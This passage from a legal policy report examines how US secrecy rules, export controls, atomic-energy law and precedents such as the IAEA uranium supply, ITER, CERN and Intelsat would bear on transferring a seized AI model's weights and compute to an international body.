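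A model that a company built for its own customers does not meet this last condition. Officials might argue that they control a model if they can forbid its export. The current order doesn't define control, but its 1995 predecessor defined it as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information, and no agency originated the company's weights. The government can still classify its own findings about a private model. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models.

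The seizure in the test case would give the government ownership of the weights, so an official could classify them. He couldn't do so to restrain competition, so he couldn't use secrecy just to protect the international body from rivals. Once the weights were classified, everyone who handled them would need a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Some of the company's best engineers are probably foreign nationals, who would have trouble getting clearance. If the company kept a copy, its position would be unclear, because the order provides penalties for federal employees, contractors, licensees and grantees, and the company might be none of these.

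Congress could pass a law making certain AI research secret, no matter who did it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for such a law. Mark and Scher expect courts to regard a ban on publishing research as a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication, which the First Amendment almost never allows. To justify the ban, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, so a secrecy law limited to weights should be easier to defend, though the Supreme Court has not decided this question.

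### Sharing ordinary secrets

Under the 2009 order, an agency may give classified information to a foreign government, a term that includes an international organization of governments. If the information came from another agency, that agency must consent, unless a statute, the order's rules or the President's direction allows the release without its consent.

If the Pentagon held the weights, its officials would apply the National Disclosure Policy, which governs the release of military secrets to foreigners. Under the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992), an official from the part of the department where a secret originated normally decides whether to release it, provided its classification does not exceed the policy's limit. Releasing anything more highly classified requires an exception from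 the Secretary of Defense, his deputy or a special committee. An international organization qualifies to receive secrets if states created it by agreement and it can own property, make contracts, bind its members and go to court. The AI body could presumably meet these conditions.

The official has to find that:

- the disclosure fits American foreign policy,
- it fits American military and security objectives,
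- the recipient will protect the secret about as well as the United States does,
- the United States will get benefits at least equal to the value of the information,
- the disclosure includes no more than its purpose requires.

The last requirement is a problem for the test case. Under the directive, the Pentagon may explain how to operate and maintain equipment it sells, but must withhold research data and production know-how. The source code that trains the next model is production know-how, and the international body needs it. The transfer would therefore almost certainly require an exception, and the Pentagon would have to settle that early, because officials need authorization before they make any proposal that could lead to disclosure.

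The directive also bars the Pentagon from disclosing a private firm's trade secrets without the firm's consent, unless legislation allows it. This rule would apply if an administration had obtained access to a company's model but not title to it.

Recipients must accept conditions too. They may use the secret only for agreed purposes, must clear their staff and report leaks, and may not show it to a third country without written American permission. These conditions are hard to reconcile with the promise to let the body direct the project. Six founders could vote to publish a model and still need an American agency's permission. The founders could avoid this if the United States declassified the weights on transfer and the body protected them under common security rules. The United States could itself need permission to share models that the body trained later, since the Pentagon may not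 disclose combined information unless everyone involved agrees.

These are the executive branch's own rules, so the President can change them or direct a release himself. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced his authority over classified information to his role as commander in chief. But authority to reveal a secret does not include authority to give away federal property, and handing over a permanent copy of the weights would arguably do both.

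### Atomic secrets

The Atomic Energy Act protects what it calls Restricted Data: information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and about producing nuclear material or using it for energy. Such information is secret from the start, even if a private person works it out, and stays so until the government declassifies it. The 2009 order expressly leaves the Act in charge. The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* section, which dates from 1954, forbids exchanging this data with other nations until there are "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive uses of atomic energy. The only exceptions are in section 144 of the Act, printed in the Code next to *Access to Restricted Data*:

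| Who may receive the data | For what |
|---|---|
| Another nation | Civilian reactors, health and safety, and other peaceful uses, but no weapon design |
| Another nation, or a regional defence organization to which the United States belongs | Defence plans, training, assessing enemies, and compatible delivery systems |
| A nation that has made substantial progress on its own atomic weapons | Improving those weapons |
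| Another nation | Research and design of military reactors |
| Another nation | Accounting for weapons and nuclear material, verifying treaties, and setting classification standards |

NATO, as a regional defence organization, can receive data only for the four purposes in the second row. Its members signed an agreement on atomic information in 1955 and replaced it with a broader one in 1964. The shared information is called ATOMAL, after the marking on the documents. In 1955 American law still forbade telling NATO anything important about the design or fabrication of the nuclear parts of a weapon. Congress removed that ban in 1958 and added compatible delivery systems to the permitted purposes, so that allies could adapt their aircraft and missiles to carry American warheads.

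The United States still can't give NATO data for building bombs or military reactors. After 1958 it could give weapon data to Britain, which had already tested its own bombs, but not to West Germany, even though American nuclear weapons were based there.

The procedure for sharing with NATO is set out partly in the Act, in a section that the Code prints after *Effect of international arrangements*, and partly in the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Atomic Information to Foreign Governments and Regional Defense Organizations* (2011):

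1. The Secretary of Defense submits a proposed agreement for cooperation to the President, stating its terms, duration and scope.
2. In the agreement, the recipient guarantees its security measures and promises not to pass Restricted Data to unauthorized people or beyond its jurisdiction without American consent.
3. The President approves the agreement and finds in writing that it will promote the common defence and security without unreasonable risk.
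4. The agreement goes to Congress for 60 days of continuous session, and takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. Until 1985 the two houses could block an agreement without the President, but now he can veto their resolution.
5. A joint group from the Defense and Energy Departments then checks each proposed disclosure against the agreement. If it refuses, the official who wanted the disclosure can appeal to both departments.

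These rules would apply directly to the test case only if the weights contained Restricted Data. The weights might contain it if the government had trained the seized model further on nuclear weapon designs. The government could not then give that version to the international body, which is not a nation and would be hard to classify as a regional defence organization because its members range from New Zealand to Germany. The simplest solution would be to transfer a version from before that training.

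The Atomic Energy Act's provisions have no effect where they conflict with a later "international arrangement", which the Act defines to cover agreements approved by Congress as well as treaties. A founding treaty could therefore be written to allow sharing that the Act would otherwise prohibit, though senators would surely notice such a provision.

An AI law could also copy the atomic procedure, in which Congress sets the permitted purposes once and can block each later agreement but doesn't have to approve it. The procedure would work less well for model weights. Officials can tell an ally how a warhead fits on a missile without explaining how to build one, but they can't remove dangerous knowledge from a model nearly as cleanly. To share only some of a model's abilities, they would have to keep the weights and let allies query the model through a filter.

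### Why foreign staff count as exports

Export controls also apply to technology that was never classified. The Commerce Department runs the main system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export. So is releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States, because that person can take the knowledge home. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the regulations treat it as an export to the person's own country, so letting a Japanese engineer study a controlled model's source code in Virginia counts as an export to Japan. Permanent residents generally don't count as foreign for this purpose.

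In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the list of controlled technology. Its rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted most exports to companies based in 18 friendly countries and territories, including all eight partners in the test case. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

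### The June 2026 restrictions

Thirteen months later the same administration imposed a much stricter control on two models. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected users. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring an "individually-validated license" for any export of either model, including deemed exports (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The restriction applied to foreigners inside the United States, as Kahn (2026) reported the next day, and even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

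Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't tell which users were American, so it switched off both models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow.

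Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence, without writing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which is meant to keep items away from the military intelligence services of certain hostile countries.

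The controls lasted 18 days and ended in stages. On 26 June the department let a limited group of vetted organizations use Mythos 5 again. Its letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, also exempted those organizations' foreign employees, and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement. On 30 June Anthropic announced, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that the department had lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company had agreed to security commitments.

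The legal basis was open to challenge. A blog essay for the Harvard Law Review argues that Lutnick never explained which military intelligence uses the models would serve, and suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exception for widely distributed software. It also questions what was being exported. Most foreign customers never receive the weights. They send a question to a server and get an answer back, which is not obviously a transfer of technology. Members of the House also sent questions to the department. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told a House committee in July that the law had not required him to consult other agencies.

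No court has ruled on any of this. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic chose to negotiate. But Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued the government. Such a case would be hard to win even with good arguments, because the 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the usual judicial review.

If the government's view is right, the United States could not avoid export law by keeping the weights at home and giving the allies supervised access. Even if supervised access did not dispose of federal property, it might still require an export licence for every foreign user.

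### What the test case would need

An existing exception to export licensing covers much of the initial transfer. A federal agency may export without a licence to carry out a government programme with foreign governments or an international organization, if the law authorizes the programme and the President controls it by other means. A statute approving the international body would satisfy the first condition. Without one, the government would be relying on the exception for a programme that no law had authorized.

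The exception helps less once the body owns the weights, because the body is not a federal agency. The export regulations cover anything in the United States, whoever owns it. If the two models' restrictions had applied to the body's model, its director would have needed a licence to copy the weights to a data centre in the Netherlands or to give a Korean researcher access in Virginia. The Commerce Department could solve this by adding an exception to its regulations, which already contain exceptions for the official work of the International Atomic Energy Agency and of the organization that polices the ban on chemical weapons. The new exception should cover the models the AI body trains later and its staff of every nationality, as the Mythos letter did for the staff of the vetted organizations.

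Two variations would change the answer:

- If the government had adapted the model for weapons, the State Department's stricter arms export rules could apply. They exempt much defence trade with Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, but the other five partners would need licences or a new exemption.
- If the founders split the encrypted weights among themselves, sending out the pieces might not count as an export at all. The regulations exclude unclassified technology that is securely encrypted from end to end, until somebody releases the means to decrypt it. Classifying the weights would forfeit this exclusion.

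A regulation would not reassure the partners for long, because the department that wrote it could repeal it or send the body a letter like the one Anthropic got. The body's voting rules would not protect them either, since the commerce secretary can act without its vote, as Lutnick did when he cut off every foreign user of a model in an afternoon. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, argues that the administration treated allies as adversaries and gave them another reason to build their own AI. Kerry was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks damaged European trust in American technology companies.

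The partners should therefore ask Congress to put the exemption in the statute and to let it be suspended only on stated grounds, after notice to the other founders. A later Congress could still repeal it. The partners would be safer if a working copy of the weights were outside the United States before any dispute began, but American security officials would like that arrangement least.

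## What does the supply of nuclear material to the IAEA show?

The United States has once before promised an international organization a share of a strategic technology that the federal government monopolized. In 1957 it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power. Congress then authorized the government to supply the Agency with 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in both reactors and bombs. This is the closest American precedent for the transfer in the test case, where the government already owns the technology and wants to pass it on. The Chamizal settlement is a better precedent for the earlier step of taking private property on another country's behalf.

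The episode shows that Congress can authorize such a transfer and attach detailed conditions. It gives much weaker support for handing over a whole programme, and hardly any of the uranium ever moved through the Agency.

### The federal monopoly

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made all fissionable material in the country, "now or hereafter produced", the property of a new Atomic Energy Commission, and entitled anyone who lost an interest in it to just compensation. Congress thus took title to a whole class of property by statute, without a separate court case against each owner. It could do the same with an AI company's weights and code.

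The Act barred the Commission from distributing fissionable material to any foreign government. But section 8 already provided that a later international arrangement would override the Act. Baruch's plan for international ownership was still before the United Nations at the time, and if adopted, it would have overridden the Act under section 8.

Congress decided in advance that the treaty would override the Act, so judges would not have to infer a repeal, as they might have to with the AI agreement. When Congress rewrote the law in 1954, it kept the rule but narrowed it, so that the arrangement overrides the Act only "to the extent and during the time that it conflicts" with the arrangement. If the arrangement ended, the old restrictions would apply again. The rule is still in the U.S. Code.

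An AI statute could use the same rule for export and secrecy law. But the rule only removes prohibitions. It doesn't clearly authorize anyone to give away federal property, an issue Congress dealt with separately.

### Eisenhower's pool

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers contribute fissionable material to an international agency for peaceful use. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) explains that he wanted the agency to draw material away from weapons. Bechhoefer and Stein had both advised the American negotiators.

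The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* followed nine months later. It kept federal ownership, but Congress found federal title essential only "while such special nuclear material is within the United States". This suggests that title could pass once the material was abroad.

Section 124 of the Act, headed "International Atomic Pool", lets the President enter into an arrangement with a group of nations for cooperation in "the nonmilitary applications of atomic energy". Despite its heading, the section doesn't create a pool or mention a transfer of title. The cooperation also required a separate agreement under section 123. That agreement needed much the same guarantees and presidential finding as an agreement to share atomic secrets with NATO, plus the recipient's guarantee that it would not use the material for weapons or any other military purpose. In 1954 the agreement had to be before Congress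 for only 30 days.

The President might have been able to supply nuclear material to an international agency under the 1954 Act alone, because section 124 referred to section 54, which governed the distribution of material abroad. But section 54 mentioned only distribution to "any nation", so his authority was arguable until Congress removed the doubt in 1957.

Section 124 is still in force and appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *International atomic pool*. It covers only atomic energy, so it gives a President no power over AI models.

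### What Congress authorized in 1957

Seventy states signed the Agency's founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956. The U.S. Senate consented to it in June 1957, on the understanding that the United States would leave if the Agency adopted an amendment the Senate had rejected. Congress then passed the *International Atomic Energy Agency Participation Act* (1957), which became law on 28 August.

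Most of the Act concerns American participation. The President appoints a representative with the Senate's consent, can dismiss him at will, and tells him how to vote. Congress authorized "such sums as may be necessary" for the American share of the Agency's expenses, with no cap, though it still had to appropriate the money. Federal employees could work for the Agency for three years and then return to their old jobs. If the Senate rejected an amendment the Agency had adopted, the authority to take part and pay would end automatically, except as needed to wind up American membership.

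Section 7 of the Act dealt with the uranium. It amended section 54 so that the Agency could receive only the amounts that Congress authorized, for the periods that Congress authorized. It then authorized:

1. 5,000 kilograms of "contained uranium-235";
2. a further amount equal to everything that all the other members made available by 1 July 1960.

"Contained" refers to the uranium-235 inside a larger quantity of uranium. If the uranium were 20% enriched, for example, 25,000 kilograms of it would contain the 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235.

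The Commission had to charge at least its published domestic price for the uranium, although it could give a group of nations up to $50,000 worth a year for peaceful research or medical therapy. That amounted to a few kilograms at the prices of the time. The conditions in section 123 also applied.

Congress has since changed the scheme several times. In 1961 it added 500 grams of uranium-233 and three kilograms of plutonium, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Foreign distribution of special nuclear material*. In 1964 it dropped the rule that the United States must always hold title to licensed material. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2024), an updated text of the law, marks the old ownership section as repealed.

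In 1974 Congress let the Commission set further amounts for the Agency, unless both houses objected within 60 days by concurrent resolution, which does not need the President's signature. That veto is probably invalid under *INS v. Chadha*. Since 1978, the supply has also required an export licence, except for small quantities for purposes such as laboratory samples.

After the Senate had approved the treaty, Congress still passed a statute authorizing the transfer of property and specifying the amount. Someone who shares Judge MacKinnon's view of the Panama Canal treaty could cite this as evidence that only Congress can dispose of federal property. It is weak evidence, because the treaty did not oblige any member to supply uranium, and so contained no promise of property that could have taken effect without legislation.

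### Who keeps the uranium, and who decides its use

The IAEA Statute separates possession of nuclear material from control over its use. Under Article IX, members offer as much fissionable material as they think advisable, on terms they agree with the Agency. The supplier may store the material in its own facilities or, if the Agency agrees, in an Agency depot.

Wherever the material is, the supplier must deliver it to another member "without delay" when the Agency asks. The Agency's Board of Governors decides how members may use it, and a supplier can't reserve its contribution for a particular project. Each state on the Board has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions. The other governors could therefore outvote the United States on who received American uranium, although the United States still decided how much to offer.

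The United States could copy this arrangement for the cluster in the test case. The machines would stay in the United States, perhaps under American ownership, while the international body decided which projects could use them. The United States could still refuse to obey, but it would be breaking a clear obligation to deliver.

The Agency must protect the material it stores against theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure", and must not concentrate large amounts in one country or region. Forethought's plan to divide the data centres between the United States and other founders has a similar purpose. Bechhoefer and Stein suggested storing the uranium on an island, where guards could dump it into the sea in an emergency; the equivalent for a data centre would be a kill switch.

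The Statute doesn't specify whether members sell or lease their material to the Agency. Bechhoefer and Stein approved of this because it let the Board fit each deal to the supplier's law. They thought the legal form relatively unimportant as long as the safeguards worked. This flexibility is another reason for the nine states to settle the transfer of assets separately from their founding charter. But the legal form would matter more for model weights, because an outright owner could copy or publish the file unless the agreement forbade it.

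Article X also allows members to contribute services, equipment and facilities, but gives no detail. Under Article XI, a state asks for help with a project, the Board considers whether it is useful, feasible and safe, and the two sign an agreement that sets the charges and bans military use.

The safeguards in Article XII bind a member state only if it gets help with a project or an arrangement puts it under inspection. Inspectors then have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material. If a state breaks the rules and doesn't correct the problem, the Agency can stop supplying it and demand the material back. Bechhoefer and Stein admitted that recovering the material would depend on the state's cooperation.

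### Why so little uranium moved

The United States made by far the largest offer. The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms of uranium-235 and Britain 20, so the matching promise added little to the American total. The Agency did not build up a large stock. In its first supply deal, it arranged for Canada to supply about three tonnes of natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor. Later deals mostly involved small amounts for research, though in the 1970s the Agency also arranged the supply of American fuel for power reactors in Mexico and Yugoslavia.

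Most countries got their uranium directly from a supplier state. Eisenhower had set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for distribution abroad, four times the fixed amount that Congress authorized for the Agency. By the time the Agency was ready, the United States had signed dozens of bilateral agreements. In a direct deal, the United States could choose its customers, carry out its own inspections and take the political credit. Buyers saved little by going through the Agency, since the 1957 Act required the Commission to charge at least the domestic price either way. Uranium turned out to be plentiful, so few countries needed a common reserve.

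The Agency did become important as an inspector. Bechhoefer and Stein had predicted that some countries would prefer international inspectors to American ones, and in the 1960s the United States began to hand inspections under its bilateral agreements over to the Agency.

The uranium scheme was optional, which matters for the eight partners in the test case. If the United States can offer direct access to its models on easier terms, other countries may have little reason to use the international body. A law that allows the President to supply the body also doesn't require any President to do so.

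The Agency got a large fuel reserve of its own only in 2019. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards a bank of low-enriched uranium, which can fuel power stations but is unsuitable for bombs. The offer depended on governments adding $100 million. Congress provided about $50 million, and most of the rest came from the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway.

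The Board approved the bank in 2010, and Kazakhstan agreed in 2015 to host it. In late 2019 French and Kazakh companies delivered 90 tonnes of uranium, roughly one full load for a large reactor. The Agency owns the uranium. A member can buy some if exceptional circumstances cut off its supply, it can't get fuel elsewhere, and it accepts full safeguards.

The United States gave the bank money instead of uranium, so Congress had to appropriate funds but did not have to approve a disposal of federal property. The United States could likewise pay for new chips for the AI body instead of transferring the seized cluster. But the body could get the company's weights this way only if the owner agreed to sell or license them.

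### Applying the scheme to the test case

| Step | Nuclear material | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire title | The 1946 Act took ownership and promised compensation | A statute takes the listed weights, code and chips |
| Remove legal obstacles | A later international arrangement overrides the Act while it lasts | The founding agreement overrides named export and secrecy laws |
| Join the organization | The Senate consented to the Statute | The Senate approves a treaty, or both houses pass a statute |
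| Authorize the transfer | Section 54 named the Agency and the amount | A statute names the body and each asset |
| Control the American vote | The representative follows the President's instructions | The American delegate does the same |
| Approve the terms | A section 123 agreement banned military use and limited onward transfers | A separate agreement covers each new model |
| Deliver | The Agency could call for material held by members | The body calls for computing time or a copy of the weights |

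Congress could name the first model and let an agency add later ones, subject to the same 60-day review as agreements on atomic secrets.

The scheme included no promise like the one to let the international body direct the AI project. The IAEA's Board could decide who received donated uranium, but it had no authority over American nuclear laboratories or enrichment plants.

### Where the comparison fails

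A country that gives away 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 has that much less. Inspectors can compare what a reactor received with what remains and investigate any difference. Because the reactor uses up its fuel, a supplier can also punish misuse by refusing the next delivery. These controls don't work for model weights. Copying the weights leaves the original intact, so inspectors would find nothing missing, and a body that has the file can keep using it without another delivery. A limit on quantity would therefore achieve little, and the statute would have to limit who may hold copies and where.

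Compute is much more like uranium. An hour of chip time can be used only once, and the owner can measure it and refuse to supply more. Congress could, for example, authorize 500 million chip-hours a year and promise to match whatever the other eight states contribute. The 1957 Act is a good model for such a promise.

Another difference is that the government had made nearly all of the nuclear material itself, so Congress took little from private owners in 1946. No company had a reason to claim, when the 1957 transfer was made, that the government had seized its property for foreigners. The transfer is therefore not evidence of whether a court would accept the test case's seizure as a public use. The Treasury also faced nothing like the $260 billion bill in the earlier invented example.

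Finally, the Agency was to receive material for peaceful use, while the United States kept its bombs, the plants that enriched the uranium and the secrets of weapon design. In the test case, the international body would get the source code and the power to direct future training as well as the weights. That is closer to giving the Agency the enrichment plants and letting other countries help decide what they produce, which Congress did not authorize in 1957.

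Separating peaceful from military uses was difficult even for uranium. The Soviet Union at first opposed the plan because power reactors also produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs. Safeguards took up about half of the debates at the conference on the Statute, and India in particular objected to the Agency's power over plutonium from its members' reactors. The final text let states keep, under inspection, the plutonium they could use for research or as reactor fuel.

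Governments can supply uranium at an enrichment too low for a bomb. A general-purpose model can't be reliably restricted in this way, because people may use the same weights to help a hospital or to plan a cyberattack. If Congress limited the transfer to "nonmilitary applications", the international body would therefore have to supervise how people used the model.

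## How do states contribute equipment and computing time to joint projects?

States often make in-kind contributions to joint projects, meaning they provide equipment, services or computing time instead of money. They usually keep their national programmes and hand over only what the joint project needs. Hardly any uranium moved through the IAEA, but several joint projects that received American equipment and money worked on a much larger scale.

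| Project | Legal instrument | Title | Extra costs | Intellectual property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER fusion reactor | Agreement of seven members, authorized in the US by statute | Passes to the organization, normally on acceptance | The member supplying the part pays | The side that makes an invention keeps it and licenses the others |
| Large Hadron Collider at CERN | Agreement between CERN and two US agencies | Accelerator parts join CERN's machine, while contributors usually keep detector parts | The US total was fixed | Mostly open publication |
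| Intelsat satellites | Two linked agreements and a 1962 US statute | Co-owned at first, then the organization's | Investors share them | Members get free access |
| European Future AI Initiative | A European consortium, still in preparation | The computers' owners would keep them | Undecided | Undecided |

The United States could contribute the test case's cluster and computing time on terms like these, but none of the four projects has terms that would work for model weights.

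### ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France, meant to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, can produce useful energy. Its members are the European Union (through Euratom, its nuclear community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They signed the founding treaty in Paris on 21 November 2006, according to the IAEA's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2007). Europe pays five elevenths of construction costs, about 45%, and each other member pays one eleventh. Once the reactor is running, the American share rises to 13%.

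The members planned to contribute roughly nine tenths of the construction in kind. They valued each component in advance, in a special unit worth $1,000 at 1989 prices. The values are in a technical document that the European Commission lists separately from the treaty. A member that delivers a component gets the agreed credit whatever the component cost, so if a magnet costs twice the estimate, the member supplying it pays the difference.

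Equipment that a state promises to a joint project can cost far more than it expected. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that the estimated cost of the American share of ITER, an international fusion reactor, had grown from $1.1 billion to about $4 billion. Governments accept this risk because they can spend most of the money at home and their own companies learn to make the parts. Several ITER members wanted to learn the same skills, so the project divided some components among them, which made the reactor harder to put together.

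ITER also needs cash for its staff and for assembly, so a member can't contribute only equipment. In 2021 the ITER Organization recorded €531 million in cash contributions and €180 million in kind, though the split over the whole project may differ.

ITER's members normally contribute parts rather than the money to buy them. Each member has a domestic agency that orders components from its own industry and delivers them. The European agency is in Barcelona. The American one is a project office at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which a contractor runs for the US Energy Department.

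Congress authorized American participation before the treaty existed. Section 972 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 let the Secretary of Energy negotiate an agreement, which had to:

- define the American financial contribution,
- give American manufacturers at least a proportionate share of the high-technology components,
- protect the United States from paying for overruns on other countries' components,
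- guarantee full access to ITER's data,
- give the United States a part in collective decisions.

Congress also barred spending on construction until it had received the agreement and supporting reports. The ITER agreement is therefore a congressional-executive agreement that Congress approved in advance, with conditions on its content. The section does not expressly authorize giving away federal property, but Congress knew that members would contribute mostly components, and nobody seems to have challenged the transfers. A court would probably infer that authority for magnets that Congress funded for ITER, but it would be much less willing to do so for a seized company.

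The authorization didn't guarantee the money. For 2008 the administration asked for $160 million for ITER, and Congress provided about $11 million.

### One American magnet

The central solenoid is a stack of six magnets in the middle of the reactor, which drives an electric current through the fuel. The United States is supplying it. The first magnet reached France in these steps:

1. The ITER Organization and the American project office agreed on the specification and the credit.
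2. In 2011 the project office hired General Atomics, a company in California, to build the six magnets and a spare.
3. Japan made the superconducting cable as part of its own contribution and shipped it to California.
4. General Atomics wound almost six kilometres of cable into the magnet, heated and insulated it, and tested it at 40,000 amperes.
5. The magnet left the factory in June 2021, crossed the Atlantic from Houston and arrived at the site that September.
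6. The ITER Organization checked it against the specification before accepting it.

When a contribution is accepted, title normally passes and the member has earned its full credit. Until then, the contributing country bears most of the risk of loss or defects. The Japanese cable complicates this, because a mistake in California could have ruined a Japanese contribution as well as an American one. An AI cluster could easily raise the same problem if Germany contributed networking equipment to a data centre that the United States was building.

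The ITER Organization's *Intellectual property* describes rules on inventions that distinguish background property, which a member or its contractor already had, from property generated during the project. Members must share both under certain conditions, by licence or commercial arrangement. Licences for publicly funded fusion research are generally free, but trade secrets that a company brings to the project get more protection. According to an older ITER Organization page, the organization owns the copyright in works based on the project's results.

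These duties would achieve little if they bound only governments, because contractors do much of the work. The US Department of Energy therefore writes them into its contracts. Its contract for the Idaho National Laboratory includes the full text of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* as an attachment.

### CERN: contributing without joining

The United States has never been a member of CERN, but in December 1997 its Energy Department and National Science Foundation agreed to contribute $531 million toward building CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Of this, $331 million was for the detectors that record particle collisions and $200 million was for the accelerator. American laboratories spent $110 million of the accelerator money on magnets and other parts, and CERN spent the remaining $90 million on purchases from American companies.

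The two agencies relied on their existing powers to support research. Congress never approved the agreement as a treaty or passed a special statute for it, but it appropriated the money each year. The fixed total protected the United States when CERN announced in 2001 that the project would cost hundreds of millions of Swiss francs more than planned, and CERN and its member states had to deal with the overrun.

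At CERN, title to contributed equipment depends on what the equipment is for. The accelerator magnets became part of a machine that CERN owns and runs. Detectors belong to large collaborations of universities and laboratories. Under CERN's usual conditions, an institute that brings equipment to an experiment keeps title to it and is expected to remove it when the experiment ends.

A contributor may have to help with equipment after delivering it. In March 2007 a support broke inside a magnet from Fermilab, an American laboratory, during a pressure test in CERN's tunnel. Fermilab's engineers helped design the repair and carry it out. A government that gave away a computing cluster should expect similar requests, particularly if only the company's former staff knew how to run it.

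The United States contributed to CERN's Large Hadron Collider and American scientists got access to it, but the country got no vote on CERN's governing council. Allies could contribute money or chips to an American AI project on the same terms. The United States would then not have to transfer the project, but its partners would have no say in which models the project trained or released.

CERN's rules on results are unsuitable for a secret AI model because its founding convention requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The convention also excludes military work.

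### Intelsat and the company that held the American share

A private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), held the American share in Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Congress created Comsat through the Communications Satellite Act of 1962 and told it to build a global satellite system with other countries. Half the shares went to telephone and telegraph companies and half to the public. Each group had six directors on the board of fifteen, and the President appointed the remaining three. Comsat raised $200 million from its share sale, and investors wanted more shares than it had to sell.

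The Act declared that Comsat was not a government agency, although the President supervised its dealings with foreign governments. The United States could therefore influence the company's diplomacy without owning its satellites.

In 1964 Intelsat's founding states signed an interim agreement, and each state or its chosen telecommunications body signed a second, commercial agreement. Comsat signed the commercial agreement for the United States. The signatories owned the satellites in undivided shares, in proportion to what they paid. A signatory with a 5% share owned 5% of every satellite and couldn't claim any single satellite as its own. If a launch failed, the owners shared any uninsured loss in the same proportions.

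Comsat also managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. It had ordered the first one before the other countries signed, so an American purchase became joint property.

The permanent agreements, which states began signing in 1971, took effect in 1973. They made Intelsat a legal person and gave it title to the satellites, while each investor kept a financial share in the organization. So an international body can take title to a working system, even a strategically important one. But the American share had not been seized, and it had never been federal property, so the Property Clause did not apply.

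According to Forethought, investors received a return on their money, free access to all inventions and technical data, and a share of contracts in proportion to their investment, provided the price and quality were competitive. Members kept their own earth stations. Members of an AI body could similarly own the model jointly and run it for local users in national data centres.

Comsat's shareholders paid for the American share of Intelsat but did not get complete control. Comsat started with 60.1% of the votes, based on expected use, and needed another 12.5% for important decisions. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra votes needed fell to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so if all three sided with Comsat, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it. The permanent agreements capped the American vote at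 40%, and Intelsat took over management from Comsat by 1979.

Congress could create a company like Comsat for AI. The company could hold the American share of the international body, raise its own capital, and buy or license models from developers willing to sell. The government would not need to condemn anything, and the Treasury would avoid the $260 billion bill in the earlier hypothetical. But Comsat was a new company in a new industry, with no existing business to give up. The owners of a leading AI company would want a very high price for sharing their model, and private investors might not pay it.

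### The European Future AI Initiative

A new European laboratory would rely mainly on computing time. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), on 2 December 2026. It starts with more than €1 billion, according to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Private partners, including the German technology company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million of that over five years. Libnanews reports that their contribution combines money, computing time and engineering help, in proportions the partners haven't published.

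The seven states would add 100 million hours a year on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, for five years. They haven't firmly promised this yet. The Élysée says they are "planning" it, while Libnanews and Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* report that they are still studying it.

Under the plan, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a type of organization that EU states can form for joint digital projects, would pool the computing time. The consortium would be the shareholder of a non-profit European company, the laboratory, which would hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. The states would not give the laboratory their supercomputers or control over their national AI programmes.

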